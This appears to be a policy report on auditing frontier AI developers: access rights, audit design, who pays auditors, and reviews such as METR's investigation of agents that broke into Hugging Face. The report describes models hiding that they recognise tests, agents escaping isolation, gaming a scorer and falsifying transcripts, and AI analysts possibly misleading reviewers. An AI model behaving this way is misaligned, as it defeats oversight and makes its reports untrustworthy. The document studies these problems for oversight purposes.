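A test is good evidence of how a model behaves in real use only if the model behaves the same way when tested. Many models can now tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each closed developer's model family, the newest model scored highest.

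Asking models whether they are being tested measures whether they can tell, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer. The unprompted rate is hard to observe because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for two successive Anthropic models. Asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The rate at which the models mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so an auditor who relied on their visible reasoning would have concluded that they were recognizing tests less often.

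Anthropic has looked for such awareness inside its models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings from Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model's internal signals suggested it was privately considering whether it was being tested. In June, Anthropic described the rates for Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized".

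It is less clear how much this distorts results. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of other episodes. If suspicion caused the whole difference and arose in a fifth of episodes, the test would show 36% unsafe behaviour, compared with 39% in real use, an error that would rarely change a verdict. The study also found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model suspected a test, noted that refusing might be the correct response, and carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

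The larger worry is rare and deliberate misconduct. A model that misbehaves only when it thinks it is unobserved could pass every test it recognises, no matter how many an auditor runs. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, since it may behave worse in a simulation because it has concluded that nothing there has consequences. In both cases, outsiders need to see how the model reached its decision, and they often cannot. *SayDo* had only summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning, and the GPT models returned theirs too rarely to support firm claims.

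### Rights of access in law

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would replace some of these negotiated arrangements with legal rights, but it treats its two kinds of outside reviewer differently. Compliance auditors, who check a developer against its own framework, would get timely access to all the records, personnel and systems "reasonably necessary" for that job, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. But the developer could require them to read material on its premises, and could restrict them from taking notes, making copies or removing anything. The permitted reasons include trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security and public safety.

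IVOs, which would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough, have a stronger position than compliance auditors. The developer's security rules for them must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. An IVO's report must also describe any material limit on its access. This would put into law the principle, argued for by Casper and colleagues, that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what the auditor could see. A compliance auditor's report must describe its methods and the nature of the information reviewed, but the bill does not expressly require it to list what the developer withheld.

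Neither access clause mentions weights, fine-tuning or a minimum period for testing. A compliance auditor may seldom need them, since Northmoor's test logs and approval records would answer most questions about whether it kept its promises. An IVO probably would need them, and would have to argue that they are reasonably necessary.

European law gives the strongest right of access to the regulator. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Source code alone would reveal less than it might seem to, because it contains the instructions for training and running a model but not the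 weights that training produced.

Private evaluators in Europe depend instead on what the company grants them under the Code. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring signatories to provide at least the first level of access they define, including unfiltered versions of the model and visible reasoning, but they accept that its wording leaves room for disagreement.

### Letting auditors in without letting the weights out

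Developers have good reasons to limit access. Even without the weights, an outsider can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Testing the filters produces a list of ways around them that would help an attacker. An evaluator who works for several companies may also carry know-how between them, although Casper and colleagues suspect that employees who move to competitors are the greater risk.

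One way to protect sensitive material is to have auditors visit the developer, work on its machines in a secure room and leave the material behind. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. The arrangement works well for documents and interviews, but auditors who need to examine large electronic records depend on the developer's equipment. METR did not have time to read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it used AI agents to analyse them. This used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, which also raised METR's limit on processing speed tenfold. A developer that provided a room and files but no such tools could comply with an access rule and still leave the auditor unable to finish.

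The other main reply is remote analysis, in which the auditor's code runs on the developer's servers. Northmoor would give the auditor a mock version of Heron for writing and debugging a test, then run the finished code on the real Heron and return only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access, because the auditor can run almost any internal test without being able to copy the weights.

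The results can leak information, however. Some combinations of internal signals would let a recipient reconstruct the weights, so someone has to decide which results can be released. Casper and colleagues suggest a formal process for settling objections. The auditor also has to trust that Northmoor ran the code on Heron and not on a better-behaved substitute. Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need for that trust, but Charnock and colleagues expect that these tools will have to become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them at scale.

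*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the auditors may not read. METR's experience with AI analysts is a warning about the second option. The analysts overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one early chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. METR could not rule out that the analysts had misled it. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack.

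## How an audit of a frontier developer runs and what outside reviews have found

A compliance audit checks whether a company kept its promises, while an adequacy assessment checks whether those promises were good enough. Two auditors with the same access to Northmoor could therefore reach opposite verdicts and both be right. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, reserves adequacy assessments for licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs).

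### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose Northmoor's framework requires any model that can break into well-defended networks to have a filter that blocks at least 90% of a fixed set of harmful requests. Heron reaches that level of ability, and Northmoor installs a filter that blocks 94% of the requests in testing. The compliance auditor reads the test log, confirms that the test came before the release, finds the responsible executive's approval and reports that Northmoor complied.

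An IVO would look at the 6% of requests that get through, because an attacker whose request is blocked can reword it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94^20 ≈ 0.71). This estimate is crude because real attempts are not independent and Northmoor could suspend an account after a few blocked requests. But if Northmoor has no rule for suspending such accounts, the IVO would have good reason to call the safeguard inadequate.

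A developer can also fail a compliance audit while creating little risk. For example, Northmoor might build an excellent filter but release Heron without an approval that its framework requires.

The best argument for starting with compliance audits is that they depend less on unsettled science. An auditor can determine whether an executive approved a release in March without an agreed measure of loss of control. The drawback, as with California's SB 53, is that companies have a reason to promise little. Illinois has still chosen this kind of audit for the yearly checks that SB 315 will require from 2028.

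Under the House bill, the largest companies would send the government a summary after each adequacy assessment. The summary would also have to include the IVO's view of whether the company followed its framework, so two outside bodies would check each company's compliance.

### From scope to findings

An audit of Northmoor would begin by setting which models it covers, over what period, and whether it includes the company's own use of Heron. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who studies only one part can draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. For example, Heron's public filter might work well while Northmoor's engineers use a copy without one.

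The auditor then turns the framework into criteria. Northmoor's promise about break-ins leaves open which networks count as well defended and how much human help counts as expert. The auditor should settle these definitions before looking at the results, because an auditor who already knows the results could determine the verdict by choosing the definitions. An IVO would take its criteria from the bill's test of acceptable risk and from the assessment plan that the Commerce Department approved when it licensed the IVO.

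The auditors then gather evidence, mostly documents and answers to questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The evaluators used a version of the report with five passages that the public one lacks, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

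The auditor also runs tests, some on the model and some on the records. If Northmoor's framework requires two managers to approve every use of the unfiltered Heron, and staff used it 300 times last year, the auditor might pick 60 of them at random. If all 60 have both approvals, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 14 of the 300 lacked one. This is good evidence that staff generally follow the rule, but the sample may leave out the use that mattered most, so a sensible auditor would also check the riskiest uses individually.

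Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a compliance auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework. The report must describe material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report. The words "substantially" and "material" leave much to the auditor's judgement.

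Most audits give the company a chance to comment before the report is final. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, though that limit is hard to enforce. The House bill gives IVOs some protection by requiring them to send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so a company could not negotiate changes to an unwelcome final report before the government saw it. A compliance auditor's report goes to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

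The developer may redact the public versions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risk, public safety or national security, but must explain what kind of material it removed and why. The rules for IVO reports are stricter. They allow only "reasonably necessary" redactions, and the federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general can ask Commerce to review any that seem too broad. Commerce then has 30 days to decide, and may read the unredacted report to do so.

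### The House bill's timetable

An IVO decides how often to report on a very large developer, but it must do so at least every six months. Suppose that an IVO reports on 1 March that Heron's filter is too weak against repeated attempts, and recommends suspending accounts after five blocked requests. The latest dates for the following steps would be these:

| Date | Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
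| 1 March | The IVO sends its report to Commerce and Northmoor | – |
| 15 March | Northmoor tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do | 14 days |
| 22 March | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough | 7 days |
| 31 March | Northmoor sends Commerce a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes the redacted report | 30 days from the report |
| 1 September | The IVO submits its next report | 6 months |

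The bill also covers findings that stop being true. Suppose Northmoor starts suspending accounts, but attackers learn to spread their attempts over hundreds of accounts. If the IVO decides on 12 May that its recommended remedy no longer works, it must send a supplemental report within seven days, by 19 May. Northmoor then has until 26 May to reply, the IVO has until 2 June to give an opinion on the reply, and Commerce must have both by 9 June. If the IVO thinks the failure poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

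Northmoor has 14 days to say what action it "intends to take", but the timetable sets no deadline for completing it. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time to check whether Northmoor had made the changes, and it must specify in its licensing rules when corrective action becomes mandatory. Much would depend on how the department wrote those rules.

The yearly compliance audit has a looser schedule. A large developer would have to hire its first auditor within a year of the bill's enactment, or within 90 days of qualifying as large if that came later. It would have to publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but the bill sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver it. The first auditor may also have little to examine, because the deadline for hiring the auditor is the same as the deadline for publishing the framework.

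### How much confidence an audit can give

A clean report on Northmoor could come from an auditor who spent a week reviewing material the company selected, or from a team that searched its systems for months. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The auditor might conclude that the tested version of Heron stayed below a danger threshold, assuming Northmoor's records were accurate. At AAL-2, the auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at risks across the company. The auditor could then also draw conclusions about how Northmoor makes safety decisions. At AAL-3, the auditor takes even fewer of the company's claims for granted. An auditor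 could rule out material deception by the company only at AAL-4.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

If they are right, today's auditors are much better able to find carelessness than fraud. This seriously limits what the House bill could achieve at first. An IVO's lead partner would have to certify that each report is accurate and leaves out nothing material, but could not know whether Northmoor had successfully hidden something. Auditors at these levels are still useful, because many failures in large companies come from confusion, haste and overlooked evidence. For example, managers may sincerely believe that a safeguard works when it does not.

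### The White House accord

On 3 December, the six signatories of the White House accord and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Semafor called "nonbinding" in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an auditor and form an internal team, both "to monitor model safety", and announce how it will introduce technical controls, which are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance.

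The auditors are due a month before the standards, so an auditor who starts in early January may have nothing under the accord to measure a company against unless the company finishes its standards early. The audits have no deadline, so the board committees may also have to review compliance before they have an audit to read.

It is also unclear what kind of audit the companies have promised. Monitoring model safety could mean a compliance audit, an adequacy assessment or a series of tests with no overall verdict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with "auditors or evaluators", which is even less specific. An evaluator can report that Heron broke into a test network without judging whether Northmoor responded properly.

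Anthropic and OpenAI had engaged outside organisations before the deadlines appeared. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and presented these as meeting its commitments under the accord. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers that claim plausible. Goodfire's work shows how broadly outside review can be defined. Its researchers will analyse the insides of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's staff improve them, which Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work.

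### What METR found after the July break-in

METR's August investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face is the most detailed outside review of a single incident so far. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining seven questions about what the agents did and why.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete in the required way, a flaw that the test's creators estimate affects 30–40% of its targets. The agents began looking for a general method of fooling the automatic scorer. They already knew how to produce the right answers, but thought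 the scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

In July, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. After the investigation, METR concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. Hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive METR found.

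METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, making it look as though they had run different commands. The cases it found were all small trials and easy to spot. It saw no sign that agents had erased records, but could not rule it out. An AI auditor therefore has to consider that the model under examination may have altered the records, in addition to the financial auditor's worry that managers may have done so.

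The main gap in METR's review is its scope, which OpenAI set. In late June, agents had gained administrator access to an internal software store and used it to leave one another messages. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage. It replaced the store on 6 July and approved a restart of experiments on 7 July. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages again. METR reported this sequence, but the scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. An adequacy assessor would have wanted to know whether the restart was reasonable given what OpenAI knew by then, and METR's report does not answer that. The scope also ended on 13 July, although OpenAI says agents compromised its own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July.

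OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims. OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from METR's report and allowed no more than 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR stands by its findings but admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its editing decisions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but an auditor with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry.

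### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Other outside reviews have started from a developer's written argument that its models are safe enough. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work or oversight. METR received the report on 3 March and published its review on 12 March. It thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but found weak reasoning in several places. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect a misaligned model. Reviewers can do this work quickly because they mostly examine the developer's argument and evidence, but they may miss a problem that the developer never measured.

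A later review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examines the danger from AI systems that do AI research. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which puts the company's reading of that threshold in doubt. An adequacy assessor might be content with the first finding, but a compliance auditor would have to pursue the second, because a company's duties under its framework can depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold, even if the risk is still low.

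Readers can check very little of the evidence behind this. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might read it differently if they could see it.

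METR did what it could within these terms by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. The House bill would improve on this for very large developers by giving the Commerce Department the unredacted report, so that one body besides the company and the assessor could judge the evidence.

### Can audits keep up?

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko writes that independent auditors have become central to plans for controlling frontier AI, but that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An audit report may describe a model that the company has since changed, and the tests behind it may not measure what newer models can do.

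The first difficulty is that public findings are out of date, partly because of the delay before each report and the interval between reports. If a report comes out d months after the date it describes, and a new one appears every T months, the latest public findings are always between d and d + T months old. For a yearly audit that takes three months to complete and publish, they are between three and 15 months old. For a report every six months with a two-month delay, they are between two and eight months old. Anthropic's August risk report described the situation on 15 July. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. METR's review of the section on automated research appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July.

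A compliance audit loses less value with age than an adequacy assessment does, because whether Northmoor followed its framework last spring will not change. An adequacy assessment is useful only while it still shows whether the safeguards are good enough, so it goes out of date whenever Heron, its uses or its attackers change. The House bill therefore sensibly gives IVOs the shorter cycle.

Brundage and colleagues propose continuous monitoring because an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors would periodically conduct deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes decisions. They would conduct another review after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated tests to monitor the things that change fastest. They would also state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse if those conditions were no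 longer met. A finding about Heron might be valid only while the current filter is running and Heron has no direct access to customers' networks. If Northmoor added that access in June, the finding would expire immediately, even if the next full audit was not due until December.

This approach works well for changes that somebody has thought to watch for, but it would not have caught the July attack in time. The agents set up their main message board on the evening of 8 July, began the attack on 11 July and had largely stopped by the end of 13 July. All of this took less than the seven days an IVO would have to write a supplemental report. Only the developer's own live monitoring could have stopped the agents while they were working. Outside reviewers can check beforehand that such monitoring exists and works, and investigate afterwards if it fails. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies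 to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

Continuous monitoring does not solve the problem of outdated methods either, because an obsolete test gives obsolete results however often it is run. The House bill would require an IVO to explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology, and would require Commerce to revoke its licence if those methods become obsolete. IVOs would therefore have a strong incentive to find better methods, though someone would still have to develop them.

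Anthropic and OpenAI are trying another approach, placing evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions as staff make them and talk to employees directly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Six METR employees now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic, which can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Working on site should let outsiders learn of events sooner. But Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

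OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will work there for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers, that models do not do this even in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. This is closer to an audit than the July investigation was, because Apollo will test specific claims. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September, when he matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access.

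Apollo's terms also show how an auditor can learn things that it cannot make public. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

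## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

A developer that can hire a lenient auditor has little need to redact the audit report. If Northmoor chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, the auditor has a reason to find as few problems as possible, even if nobody at Northmoor asks for that. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing on these terms can turn into rubber-stamping, and that the auditor's bias towards the client may be unconscious.

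Credit ratings provide some evidence that it matters who pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

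AI evaluators depend on developers for both fees and access to new models. Brundage and colleagues think this may put implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that could end the relationship. The pressure varies with how an evaluator is funded. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small organisations that can easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. By contrast, a member of Redwood Research says in the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

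Most current proposals let developers choose their own auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire their own compliance auditors and IVOs. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw.

### An invented example of auditor shopping

In a hypothetical example, developers submit 100 models for audit, and 10 are too risky to release. The auditor catches 70% of the risky models and wrongly fails 5% of the other 90. On average, 3 risky models and 85.5 acceptable ones pass, so about 3.4% of the models that pass are too risky.

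Now suppose that a developer needs only one pass and may try three auditors whose errors are independent. A risky model fails only if all three auditors catch it, which happens 34.3% of the time (0.7³), so 65.7% of risky models get through.

| Rule | Risky models that pass (of 10) | Acceptable models that pass (of 90) | Share of passing models that are too risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 3.0 | 85.5 | 3.4% |
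| One pass from three auditors | 6.6 | 90.0 | 6.8% |
| Three passes from three auditors | 0.3 | 77.2 | 0.3% |

Shopping around for an auditor doubles the share of risky models among those that pass, but it also lets through the four or five acceptable models that a single auditor would have failed by mistake. Requiring all three auditors to agree keeps out nearly all the risky models, but blocks about 13 acceptable ones.

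Assuming that audit results are independent probably exaggerates the damage, because auditors who use the same tests will tend to catch and miss the same models, so a developer that fails once would often fail again. But developers would not pick auditors at random. If they knew of one that caught only 30% of risky models, they could go there first. Seven risky models would then pass, making up 7.6% of all passes, and their developers would not have failed an audit first.

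A rule that every result must reach the regulator, like the one for IVOs in the U.S. House of Representatives bill, would deal with the three-auditor version of the problem, but it would not stop a developer from choosing a lenient IVO.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who picks and pays the auditor comes from pollution audits of factories in India. Since 1996, plants in the state of Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

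None of this worked well. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. So auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a treatment group, for which they made four changes:

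- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Re-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
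- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants that had kept the old system. About 29% of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, although 59% of the colleges' readings were over the limit. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings.

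The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore cannot have come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This result is less solid than the one on honesty. It came mainly from water pollution, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, though the researchers have good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear because the regulator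 kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors at ordinary plants reported more accurately after a recent re-check, which suggests that these two changes had some effect. Duflo and colleagues think some of the changes would fail alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with re-checks.

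### What carries over to AI developers

The most useful lesson for AI is that honest auditing depended on the terms of the job. Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit one plant and threatened dishonest firms with decertification, yet auditors still routinely filed false reports. Such rotation is also one of the most common proposals for AI auditors, and on this evidence it would do little by itself. The fee also has to cover the work, because an auditor paid for two days of testing will not spend three weeks on it.

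The re-checks are harder to copy. A second laboratory can measure the same pollutant at the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar result, but two competent assessors could honestly disagree about Heron's risk. Re-checks would work better for compliance audits, which rely mostly on records. Paying for accuracy has the same limitation, because it requires a correct answer to compare with the auditor's.

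The White House accord has six signatories, so re-checking 20% of their yearly audits would mean about one re-check a year, and it would make more sense to re-check every audit. In the study's first year, 42 audit firms worked for the plants. Random assignment is less useful when only a few organisations can do the job and some of them already have contracts with the developer.

Finally, Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's utilities, and in the year before the experiment it had done so to about one in ten of the plants that later submitted audits. Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because managers expected consequences, so an AI regulator without similar powers should not expect the same response.

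| Arrangement | What it changes | Main difficulty for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The developer cannot pick a lenient auditor | Few qualified auditors without conflicts |
| Common fund | No developer pays its own auditor | Someone independent must set fees and run the fund |
| Government payment | The auditor's client is the public | Budgets and political priorities change |
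| Rotation | Long relationships end | Each new auditor must learn the company's systems |
| Re-checks | False findings are more likely to come to light | Second opinions may differ honestly |

Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend a payment model because there is little evidence on the alternatives. A common fund, with a regulator assigning the auditors, looks like the closest match to what worked in Gujarat, and it need not cost much. The House bill's very large developers each spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so a 0.1% levy on that spending would raise at least $3.3 million a year from each company, or $20 million from six. The idea has some industry support. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic's policy framework calls for pooled funding and safeguards against auditor shopping. Fathom is a non-profit that promotes IVOs, so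 it has an interest in presenting them as widely accepted.

AI Frontiers prefers to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has a strong reason to want an accurate assessment. But cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of checking that would have let insurers limit their customers' risks as well as price them. Insurers would also have very few past AI catastrophes on which to base their prices.

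### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent audits of AI software that scores or ranks job applicants and candidates for promotion. This software is very different from a frontier model, and the audit is much simpler, mainly comparing how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. The law is still a useful example of what happens when companies hire the auditors and few people check the results.

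The law requires employers to have the software audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers.

These low figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. They do this partly by judging how much weight the software's output carries in their decisions, so two companies could use identical software and only one of them need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the company broke the law or was exempt.

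The published audits showed few signs of discrimination. A common warning sign is a group's selection rate falling below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group, and only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below that level. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell below it, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. They probably declined because a poor result could help someone sue the employer, even though the law sets no pass mark. *Null Compliance* cannot prove that employers hid bad audits on a large scale, but its findings are what one would expect if they had.

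The city's own checks were weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller of the law's first two years of enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. This was a serious failure because the department relied on complaints to find violations. It has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

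The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* suggests that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The FRONTIER Act would avoid part of this problem by requiring large frontier developers to register with the Commerce Department, which would publish a list of them. Anyone could then see which registered companies were required to provide a public audit. Operating without a current registration would carry a penalty of $10,000 a day. The Comptroller's other finding applies more directly, because a regulator that receives audit reports also needs staff who can judge their quality.

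### How the House bill would police the auditors

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let developers choose and pay their assessors, but it tries to control who can be licensed as one. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its staff are technically qualified. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the detailed rules, which would have to require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue and to audit their own staff and leadership for independence. Commerce could call on expert panels when granting or revoking licences.

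The rules for revoking a licence are unusually strict. Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if a change in its circumstances compromised its independence. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the bill's test of acceptable risk, unless it could show that it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored by the developer.

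This gives IVOs a reason to be tough, which might offset the wish to please a client. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves from later blame, leaving Northmoor with 200 recommendations and no idea which five matter. Somebody also has to notice when a verified model falls short. Commerce could use its power to order extra assessments for this, much like the re-checks in Gujarat. But the bill does not require that such checks be random, happen at any minimum rate, or be carried out by a different IVO.

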